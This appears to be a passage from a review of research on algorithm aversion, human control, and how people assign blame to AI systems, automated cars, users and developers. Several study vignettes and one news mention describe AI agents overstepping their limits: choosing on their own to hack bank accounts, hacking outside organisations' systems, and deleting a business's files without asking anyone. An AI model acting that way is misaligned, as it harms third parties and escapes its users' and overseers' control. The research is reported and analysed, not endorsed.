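The evidence so far mostly shows that control affects whether people *use* an algorithm, which is reliance and not necessarily trust. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) measured both perceived control and trust. In this experiment, 300 adults read a story about a legal decision that had turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. The story had three versions, and 100 people read each one. In one, the AI only searched for and organised documents. In another, it recommended a decision that a human reviewer could revise or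 reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming its recommendation.

The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Role of the AI | Reviewer's control | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searched documents | 5.07 | 3.15 |
| Made a recommendation | 3.94 | 3.52 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.32 | 3.73 |

Between the first and last versions, perceived control fell by a very large amount (*d* of about 2.4), while trust rose by a fairly large amount (*d* of about 0.7). If reducing human control were enough to reduce trust in a machine, trust should have fallen.

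A simple explanation is that people usually give more authority to a machine they think is capable. Readers may have assumed that an AI system doing most of the legal analysis was more advanced than one that searched documents. The search tool also did little that required their trust.

The study does not show that losing control increases trust, because the three versions of the story differed in the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene, all at the same time. Across all 300 people, higher ratings of control went with slightly lower trust (a correlation of −0.16), but that relationship comes from differences between the versions. Among people who read the same version, the published averages and spreads imply almost no correlation (about 0.04).

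Participants also rated how much a fictional reviewer could inspect, correct or override, rather than how much control they had themselves, and the stories already contained most of the answer. A reader may trust an AI system that leaves a stranger with little control and still object to having no control herself. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general rule that trust falls whenever human control does, but it provides little evidence about how people react to losing control themselves.

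### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This was true of estimates about something they saw, and of forecasts of romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. Researchers asked to guess the result expected the reverse.

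Advice experiments commonly measure this weight by asking for an estimate, giving the advice, and asking for a final estimate. The weight is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose Maria Keller expects a drive to take 40 minutes, and a navigation app predicts 60. If she settles on 50, she has moved 10 of the 20 minutes between her estimate and the app's, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the app and 1 if she adopted its prediction.

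Someone in this position makes the final decision whether the advice comes from an app or a friend, so the comparison tests what she thinks of the two advisers without changing how much control she has. But in the early experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people had to rely entirely on either the algorithm or a human forecaster, usually themselves.

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than an outside adviser's. A wish for control could explain this, but so could confidence in their own judgement. The preference was also weaker among people with expertise in forecasting, who had more reason to feel confident.

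The studies also differ in whether people had seen the algorithm make errors. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who had not yet seen the model perform chose it, so their results agree with those of Logg and colleagues more than the titles suggest. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) discusses research in which different descriptions of the human and the algorithm changed how competent people thought each was, which may explain some of the conflicting results. For example, people might prefer an algorithm to "another participant" but prefer a doctor to the same algorithm.

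### The average across many studies

Two large reviews from 2025 give a better idea of how common aversion is. Zehnle and colleagues combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI (*d* = −0.21). The result varied with context and over time, so the average is a poor guide to how people will respond to any particular use of AI.

Qin and colleagues proposed that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human and whether the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. Across the 163 studies they combined, people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for tailoring. Otherwise they tended to prefer a human.

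Ratings from the early experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues show how the need for personalisation could vary between tasks. People thought a human was better than the model at treating each business student individually, but not at treating each American state individually. In the larger airline experiment, they thought the model was slightly better at this. A student may seem more likely than a state to be an exception to a formula.

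Some recent studies use "algorithm aversion" for something broader than a preference for humans. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people at West Point, the United States Military Academy, in an aircraft identification task. It counted any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was 45.1% for the public and 44.4% at West Point. Both groups made this error more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

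These rates suggest that military training at West Point does not remove the tendency to reject good advice. But people also reject good advice from other people, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were especially reluctant to depend on a stranger. To tell how much of the reluctance behind a 45% rejection rate is about algorithms, researchers would need to see how the same people respond to equally good human advice.

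### How much does control explain?

The answer depends on what the algorithm replaces. Control seems to matter a great deal when people choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Bohlen and colleagues, letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose it by 21 to 44 percentage points, which is at least as large as the effect of seeing the model make mistakes. Some of the increase may come from people thinking they can make the forecasts more accurate, but that probably explains little of it when they could change the forecasts by only 2 percentiles.

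When people choose between an algorithm and another person, they give up control either way, and their choice depends more on the type of task and their beliefs about accuracy than on a wish for control. People turn against a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if the alternative is a stranger who makes larger ones. They also prefer humans for decisions they think should take into account an individual's circumstances. The wish for control could contribute to that preference if people expect a human to listen to objections, but the reviews don't isolate this effect.

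Most of the forecasting experiments had low stakes, with bonuses of no more than about $10. Bohlen and colleagues cite research in which ethical concerns made people more averse to algorithms in high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. Someone who stands to lose 10 cents may be satisfied with being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles, but a patient might not feel much better about an automated diagnosis if she could change its confidence score from 90% to 88%.

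## Who is blamed when a machine is involved?

A person who can overrule a machine also has a part in its mistakes. Suppose the software in Maria Keller's car fails to detect the pedestrian, and she could have braked in time but was reading a message. In some experiments on crashes like this, people blame the driver more than the car. In others, they blame an automated car more than a human driver who makes the same mistake. The researchers asked people to compare different things, so these results need not conflict.

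### Two drivers or one

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that people blame the human. Most of its stories involved a car with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and steps in if the first makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine is the primary driver and the human is the secondary.

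In one version, the primary driver keeps to a safe course, but the secondary driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. Only the secondary driver has made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more than the primary driver, by about 64 points out of 100 in the first study and 58 in the second. Whether the secondary driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In the other version, the primary driver heads towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have made a mistake. Participants rated both drivers, and the human received more blame in all five studies:

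| Participants | Type of story | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online | Plain description | 16.9 points |
| 382 online | Plain description | 17.5 points |
| 389 online | Choice between one death and five | 3.6 points |
| 375 online | Imitation news article | 10.7 points |
| 2,000 matched to the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 points |

The first three figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver caused the death. The last two studies used the same articles two months apart, so the drop from 10.7 points to 2.6 is probably due to who took part. Participants in the earlier online studies were typically in their early thirties, while the median age in the national sample was 49. So Americans as a whole may blame the human only slightly more than the machine.

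Having a human partner also reduced the blame on the machine. In the first study, blame on a machine driver for the same mistake averaged 57 when a human supervised it and 68 when another machine did. In the second study, blame on a fully automated car averaged 76.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) used stories in which a single driver, either human or machine, made a mistake that led to a crash. Each participant read only about human drivers or only about machines. In one study, 198 people read six stories each, and in another, 317 people read five. Participants in both studies blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes, though the difference was fairly small (*d* of about 0.3).

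These findings are compatible. A machine can receive more blame than a human when each drives alone, but less when they drive together and both fail, because the human then takes some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the machine.

Blame may also depend on whether people rate the human and the machine together. Awad and Levine's participants rated the two side by side and could compare them, while Franklin and colleagues' participants had no such comparison. In Nadler's study of bad character, a difference in blame disappeared when people were judged together instead of separately. To test this here, researchers would have to describe the same two-driver crash to everyone and ask some people only about the machine.

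A 2021 study by Liu and Du also found that people blamed the machine more than the human. Participants read stories in which one or the other was solely responsible for the crash of a partly automated car. But Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the stories described the system's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". Readers may find a lapse of attention easier to forgive than a defect that the manufacturer could have found before selling the car.

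### Who could have foreseen the crash

Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought the same situations were harder for machines than for humans, and were more likely to expect a machine to make a mistake. These findings don't fit well with the explanation that people blame machines more harshly because they expect them to drive better than humans. Under the path model, blame depends partly on whether an agent could have prevented the harm, so these beliefs should have led participants to blame machines less.

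In the second study, people assigned less blame for mistakes in harder situations. Average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. But there was no sign that people forgave machines more in the unfamiliar situations that machines are supposed to find hardest.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that general difficulty was too crude a measure, because people think humans and machines are good at different things. They described six incidents to 206 people in Britain. Half read that the driver was an experienced human and half that it was an advanced computer system, both with an "impeccable safety record". In five of the incidents, the computer received more blame (*d* of about 0.4). In the sixth, pedestrians stepped into the road from in front of a stopped bus, and the human received more, by a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues' explanation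 was that a human should have known that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road.

They tested this explanation with 200 more people by changing how much warning there was. In one pair of stories, a pedestrian either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away and stepped out backwards. In another, pedestrians appeared from in front of either a bus or a lorry. Participants blamed the human more when there were clear warning signs and the computer more when there were few, presumably because they expected the computer to react faster. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), so foreseeability probably explains only part of the difference between studies.

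In the first experiment, participants gave the computer extra blame only if there was a collision, not if the car narrowly avoided one. Severity also affects how much people blame humans, but here it affected judgements of the machine more.

People may also judge automated cars more harshly than human drivers for breaking traffic rules. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues studied what they call discretionary actions, such as crossing the line in the middle of the road to avoid a pedestrian or let an ambulance through. In the first two experiments, with 129 and 152 people, the car crossed either a broken line, which British drivers may cross when it is safe, or a solid one, which was illegal to cross in the stories. Participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted it less. When the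 manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

Before running the experiments, the researchers predicted that a rule-breaking machine would seem especially abnormal, which would make it easy to imagine the car staying in its lane. If this is right, people may blame a machine for improvising even when they would want a human to improvise.

Blame and trust were related but separate judgements in the 2023 experiments. People who blamed the automated system more also trusted it less afterwards (correlations of about -0.3 to -0.5). However, their earlier trust in automated cars strongly predicted their trust after the incidents (correlations of about 0.6) but hardly predicted their blame. So someone who distrusts automated cars will not necessarily blame one for a particular crash.

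### Drivers who could hardly have reacted

The human in Awad and Levine's stories could have swerved in time, but a real driver who has been watching a car drive itself for an hour may not be able to. In a 2022 experiment, 238 people with driving licences read about a woman named Robyn, who failed to take over when her partly automated car suddenly needed her to, and the car crashed. In some versions she was paying attention, and in others the car's entertainment system or her own wandering thoughts had distracted her for a few seconds or several minutes.

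Participants rated Robyn about 31 points lower out of 100 for awareness of the situation when she was distracted, and they thought a less aware driver was less able to take control. But they did not hold her less responsible when they thought she was less able to act. They held her about 10 points more responsible when she was distracted, and it made no significant difference whether she had chosen to do something else or her mind had wandered. They also did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, and held both far less responsible than her.

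The participants' explanations make this less strange. Many said that Robyn knew she was supposed to supervise the car, or that she had accepted this duty by buying or driving it. She could not have reacted at the last moment, but she could have kept watching. Alicke makes a similar point about how people lose control. This reasoning is fair if Robyn was playing with the entertainment system, but less so if her mind wandered, because people find it very hard to keep watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene. The researchers did not tell participants this, and most participants rarely or never drove such a car.

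The researchers also asked who was "responsible" rather than who was to blame, and deliberately left the meaning of the word open. A participant could think Robyn was fully responsible, because supervising was her job, but not think she deserved much blame. The finding is strong evidence that people accept the rule that the driver has to supervise, but weaker evidence that they condemn her for failing to do something impossible.

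In these stories one agent supervises the other, but Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that act independently. Across three studies, 628 people read stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed an agent more when it had broken a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

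This agrees with Awad and Levine's finding that when only one driver makes a mistake, that driver gets the blame, whether human or machine. It also helps explain why a machine gets less blame when its human partner has also made a mistake. If people treat blame as something to divide up, the machine's share will be smaller when someone else has plausibly broken a norm. The human driver is an obvious candidate for some of that blame because they have a duty to supervise.

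### When an AI system chooses how to do it

A self-driving car has a narrow job, and its passenger chooses little more than the destination. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with limited supervision, may have to decide how to achieve what its user wants. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a study in which 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" without saying how. The system decides to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. On average, participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 and Brown's at 45.

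Carro and Lagnado then varied who had chosen what, and in a later study added the company that developed the system. These were the average blame ratings:

| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | – |
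| User tells the AI to hack the bank, and the developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, the AI chooses to hack the bank, and the developer skipped proper safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The system does the same hacking in every row, but the user receives most of the blame when he orders it. The AI system received much more blame when it chose the harmful method itself, but choosing the goal as well did not increase its blame further. This is odd if people simply blame a system more the more autonomous it is. In the third story, the AI system wanted money to gain influence over society, and Brown had only told it that he hoped to fund a political campaign. Perhaps participants already thought the system had acted on its own initiative in the second story, so giving it more autonomy added little blame.

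People still don't treat an AI system quite like a human. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI system told Brown to hack the bank and he did, he received 87 points of blame, the same as when he gave the order, and the system received 57. When the system only asked him for money and he chose to hack the bank, his blame rose to 94, compared with 74 for a system that made the same choice.

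This seems to conflict with Meier and colleagues' conclusion that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans. One difference is that Meier and colleagues' agents acted independently, while in the bank stories one agent instructed the other. Readers may doubt that an AI system can refuse a criminal instruction as a person can. But Carro and Lagnado recruited the readers of the swapped stories separately, and those readers were about seven years older on average, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

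Adding the developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36 in the story where the AI system chose the method. The AI system's blame did not change significantly. The user's blame fell even though, in the new story, he had left the system unsupervised while he shopped for groceries. When he had ordered the hacking himself, adding the negligent developer did not reduce his blame.

The drop was only just statistically significant, and the comparison was again between separately recruited groups, but a further study makes it more believable. In that study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame fell to 28, although he had done the same thing as before. The planner averaged 70 and the tool 79. Participants rated everyone on a separate scale and could have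 given all of them 100, so they did not have to blame the user less to blame the others more. They may have felt that his vague request mattered less when more of the story was about what others did.

It is unclear what people mean when they give a machine 74 points of blame. Awad and Levine compare it to saying that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes, which doesn't imply that anyone should punish the fire. Participants might also be using the machine to stand for the company behind it. If so, we would expect them to give the machine's share to the company when they can no longer blame the machine.

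### Where the machine's share goes

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom people blame when a machine is involved, with 199 Americans acting as jurors. This matters in practice because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems in 2026, and under current American law an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation.

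Each juror judged two of four stories. In the first, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the second, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from an AI system. In the third, an author's unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. In the fourth, an AI system deleted a business's files. After some training in what counts as legal fault, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself.

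Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Jurors faulted the system much more often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted files, where the company helped cause the harm, than in the other two stories. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for the deleted files because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but added that the system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed this.

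Believing that AI has a mind explained little of this. Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel assigned only slightly more fault to the system in the stories, and the relationship could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again between the other three. For the leaked manuscript, three jurors had started with identical percentages. The table shows their first answer, two ways in which someone might reasonably remove the AI system, and what one of the three jurors actually did:

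| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes the AI system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| One juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This juror shifted the AI system's 15% of the fault, plus 10 points of the company's, to the author, who was the victim, and the editor, who was the user. Suppose the injury were worth $100,000 and the court reduced the author's compensation by the author's own share of the fault. The author would then be entitled to $75,000, rather than the $90,000 due if the company had taken the system's share. If each defendant also owed only their own share and the editor had no money, the author would collect $30,000 from the company, rather than the $55,000 it would have owed with the system's share.

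Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*, and its frequency depends on which of the two middle rows is used as the standard. The argument for assigning the whole share to the company is that employers are generally liable for what their employees do and could not avoid that liability by pointing to an employee's independence. By this standard, fault leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault.

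The other standard keeps the remaining parties' fault in the same ratio. The company had 40 of the 85 points that did not go to the AI system, so it should now have 47.1% (40/85). American courts often do something similar when one of several defendants cannot pay. By this standard, fault leaked in only 26 of 95 answers (27%). The researchers left out two answers that had given the AI system all of the fault, because there was no ratio to keep.

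Another of the three jurors shows why the estimates differ so much. This juror's second answer was 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". This is leakage under the first standard, because the company did not take the full 15 points, but not under the second, because the juror only scaled up everyone's share. The remaining juror gave all 15 points to the company, which is not leakage under either standard.

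The 27% figure is more useful for studying the psychology of blame, because it counts people who changed their minds about how the victim, the company and the user compared. Someone who thinks companies should answer fully for their AI systems would care more about the 73%, which measures how often ordinary jurors would hold companies less than fully responsible. Some of the leakage by either measure may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who divide 100 points twice won't always keep the same ratios. The researchers allowed for differences of up to a tenth of the AI system's original share or one point, whichever was larger, but that may not be enough.

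In either case, many jurors seem to have thought of the AI system's fault as separate from the company's. When they could no longer assign fault to the system, they divided its share among everyone left, including the person who had been harmed, instead of moving it all to the company. Some jurors did move it to the company, and one explained that if a machine could not be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

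In a final round, the jurors also saw how their percentages would affect the money. Some learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim with at least 50% of the fault receives nothing. Alicke's theory predicts that people adjust the facts to reach the result they want, so many jurors should have moved their percentages across these thresholds. Only 10 of 258 answers (4%) crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 (2%) among jurors who had learned only about rules without thresholds. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before.

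### The wording of the story

Company announcements and news reports often describe AI systems as if they acted on their own, with phrases such as "can understand" or "promises". Similar wording can affect how much people blame another person. In earlier research, participants who read that a woman "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than participants who read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin.

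Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether this also happens with AI. They wrote two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other version used the passive voice to say that Dr. A.I. generated the recommendation, and did not mention an error. A group of 122 students then rated how responsible the AI system, the company and the patients were.

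On average, the wording made almost no difference. Students rated the AI system's responsibility at 50 out of 100 when the story described it as an agent and 49 when the story described it as a tool. Only students with little experience of AI held the system more responsible when it was described as an agent. Petersen and Almor suggest that people who don't know how a system works rely more on how it is described. Students with less experience also held the AI system more responsible in general (the correlation between experience and responsibility was -0.29).

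The result for the company is less clear. Using a statistical model that accounted for AI experience, Petersen and Almor estimated that the agentive wording reduced the company's responsibility. But the company's unadjusted average was slightly higher with the agentive wording (72) than without it (69). It is therefore too early to conclude that a company can avoid blame by writing about its product as if it were a person.

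The stories also differed in more than grammar. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", and only that version used the word "error". Its readers were therefore told that the system had done something wrong, while readers of the other version had to infer this from the statement that it generated dangerous advice. Liu and Du's stories had the same problem, because "malfunction" and "inattentiveness" describe different failures rather than the same failure in different words.

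## Do people prefer human decision-makers because a human can be blamed?

People might prefer that a human make a decision if victims can end up with some of the blame for a machine's mistake. For example, a patient might choose a doctor over an equally accurate AI system because a doctor who makes a mistake has to answer for it. If so, wanting someone to blame would help explain why people distrust machines. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because experimenters usually compare a human with a machine, and the two differ in many ways besides whether people can blame them.

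### The responsibility gap

The philosophical version of the problem starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) gives the example of someone who burns down his house with a candle. He is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect it. Operating instructions similarly give a machine's user control by describing what the machine will do.

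Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. In one example, a lift in an office tower adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The error isn't a defect either, since the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

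The argument depends on how specific a prediction has to be. A manufacturer may know that its lifts will occasionally strand people, even if it can't predict when, and it can still decide whether to sell the lifts and whether to limit what the lifts learn. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but treats this as a different question. The stranded executive might not make that distinction, since people blame the owner of a dangerous dog without thinking that the owner foresaw the particular bite.

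Harm without a culprit is also not new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) distinguishes compensation from punishment. Society can compensate people harmed by a robot without finding anyone at fault, through strict liability or an insurance fund. Punishment is harder, because most people think only those who deserve it should be punished.

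Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit to punish, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more of the work. A robot probably lacks the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Its makers often won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor were grossly careless, and any remaining blame is divided among a large team. This leaves a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

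No guilty person escapes in such a case, so Danaher worries about what people do with their unsatisfied desire to punish. They might make a scapegoat of a programmer, or lose faith in a legal system that punishes no one. In two studies with 3,559 people, published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found a similar conflict. People wanted to punish AI systems and robots for causing harm, but doubted that punishment would deter anything or serve as retribution.

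The desire to punish is less common than the argument implies, since most of the injured or ill people in the RAND survey held nobody else responsible.

Critics of both gaps reply that a person or a firm can nearly always answer for the machine. One proposal borrows the military doctrine of *command responsibility*, under which commanders answer for the crimes of their troops. The senior managers of a company that releases a robot would answer for what it does. They would know this in advance, which would make punishing them fairer and give them a reason to test the robot carefully.

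Danaher thinks this could work but sees problems with it. The doctrine's best-known case is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A manager punished under the same doctrine might also be a scapegoat. The threat of punishment could also delay robots that would save lives, and some software comes from scattered contributors who have no managers. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* adds that the dispute depends on how autonomous the robots are. A remotely controlled drone leaves no responsibility gap, because its operator decides what it does.

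Ordinary people seem to find someone to blame. Most of the jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues faulted only people and companies, and participants in the bank-hacking study readily blamed a negligent developer. A philosopher may be right that none of these people deserves punishment, but people can't be put off machines by a responsibility gap they don't notice.

Blaming a firm may still be less satisfying than blaming a person. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not content with fines for the banks.

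### Three roles, three predictions

Whether people want a human they can blame should depend on their part in the decision:

| Role | What a blameable human offers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Person deciding | Someone to share the blame for a mistake | Prefers a human adviser, unless a machine would take the blame just as well |
| Person affected | Someone to confront, sue or punish | Prefers a human, especially when harm is likely |
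| Onlooker | Someone to condemn | Finds a machine's decision less acceptable, especially if it ends badly |

A patient deciding whether to have an operation is also the person affected, so one experiment can involve two of these motives.

### The person deciding

*Do patients trust computers?* (Promberger and Baron, 2006) provides the most direct evidence that people value a human who can share responsibility. Participants imagined a physician or a computer program recommending for or against an operation. They were more likely to follow the physician. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it, and a physician's recommendation reduced their sense of responsibility more than a computer's did. This difference statistically accounted for part of their preference for the physician.

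But in a second study, people also trusted the physician more to make a good recommendation. Someone who follows advice she thinks is good has less reason to feel responsible if it turns out badly, so trust could explain both why people felt less responsible and why they preferred the physician. People can also feel less responsible without expecting someone else to take the blame.

Professionals may avoid machines partly because using one can make them look worse. American Medical News (2013) reported a study in which people did not mind when a hypothetical doctor didn't know the answer, but were bothered when the doctor consulted a computer. Victoria Shaffer, who led the study, suggested that the computer might seem to intrude on the doctor-patient relationship.

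When a decision hurts someone else, however, delegating it to a machine may protect a person well from blame. In a laboratory experiment that Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl published in 2022, people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated it to another person. This is compatible with Promberger and Baron's results, because their patients judged their own responsibility, whereas in the experiment other people decided whom to punish. A machine could therefore shield a manager from the anger of the staff even if it does little to relieve a patient's sense of responsibility. In *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a perspective article without new data, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) likewise argue that people who see an AI system as an agent tend to shift blame onto it.

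Managers who want this protection from blame should be most willing to give machines the decisions they would least like to answer for. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested this with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined being a senior manager at a large company and forecast how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some read that the company would promote the engineers with the highest forecasts, and others that it would dismiss those with the lowest. All participants could leave the forecasts to an algorithm.

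Of those dealing with dismissals, 25% used the algorithm, compared with 21% of those dealing with promotions. This difference could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract describes a tendency to delegate dismissals. The results are compatible with people delegating dismissals anywhere from about 5 percentage points less often than promotions to 14 points more often. Seeing the algorithm's errors beforehand had a larger effect. Of the participants who had seen its practice forecasts, 15% used it, compared with 30% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that people were less likely to use an algorithm after seeing it make errors.

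The experiment is a weak test of blame avoidance, though. The engineers were fictional and the participants answered online, so nobody was going to blame the participants. They also only made forecasts, and the company set the cutoff. A real manager who has to face the people she dismisses has much more to gain from saying that the computer chose them.

People may also use machines to protect their opinion of themselves, even when nobody else will find out. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, people could earn more by misreporting a die roll. When they delegated the report to a machine, they cheated more if they gave it a broad goal, such as maximising profit, than if they had to specify its rules. The broad goal apparently let them benefit from a lie without having to tell one themselves.

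### The person affected

NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers* describes research suggesting that patients will accept medical AI more readily if its care seems personal and if physicians verify its recommendations. A physician who signs off on a recommendation gives the patient someone to blame, but also a second opinion. Blame is a weaker explanation for the wish for personal care, because tailoring a treatment to a patient doesn't make anyone more accountable for it.

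People who expect unfair treatment may care more about avoiding it than about being able to blame someone afterwards. Black and low-income people are more likely to die from many diseases, and algorithms can be less biased than doctors. Starting from these facts, Bigman, Yam and colleagues report in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* that the threat of inequality made people more willing to have an algorithm decide. A biased doctor is easier to blame than an algorithm, so a strong wish for someone to blame should have made people less willing.

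Some people may even prefer a machine to avoid being blamed themselves. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites research in which people cheated more when dealing with a machine than with a human, and those who meant to cheat preferred the machine. A likely reason is that they did not have to worry about being judged.

In that earlier research nobody could detect the lie, so Protte and Mir Djawadi added an auditor. Participants saw a random number in private and reported it, and higher numbers earned more money. Either a human or a machine might check the report, and a false report could bring a large fine. When participants knew how the checking worked, the size of their lies did not differ significantly between the two auditors. When the process was unclear, they lied more to the machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the highest amount.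 This suggests that people care less about the absence of a human judge when they know the rules, though the experiment did not measure trust.

### What onlookers will accept

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked people in the United States and Canada whether it was appropriate for a human or a machine to make various decisions about life, death or freedom. Each participant read about only one of the two. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher numbers mean more acceptable, were:

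| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human by 0.9 points when the child died and by 0.7 points when he regained control of his body. If onlookers mainly wanted someone to blame, the bad outcome should have increased that preference much more. Those two experiments also described the doctor and the machine differently, so a larger study of the missile strike, which varied only the outcome, gives a better comparison. The missile either killed the children or killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders, and the preference for the human did not differ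 significantly between the two versions.

People may want an accountable decision-maker however things turn out, just as they want a surgeon to have a licence even if the operation succeeds. That explanation is reasonable, but these ratings can't distinguish it from a belief that machines are unfit to make the decision.

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that machines seem to lack a full mind. Participants thought the machines could plan and think less well than the humans and could hardly feel at all, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the aversion. This explanation overlaps with blame, because in the path model an agent without the right kind of mind can't deserve blame. But people might also want the decision-maker to understand what is at stake for the child, which requires a mind. When the researchers gave the medical machine an expressive voice and had it describe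 its emotions, people thought it slightly more able to feel but found its decisions no more acceptable.

People may also dislike how they expect a machine to reason. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people. Participants expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to do whatever produces the best overall result, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. Naming a manager to take the blame would not address that objection.

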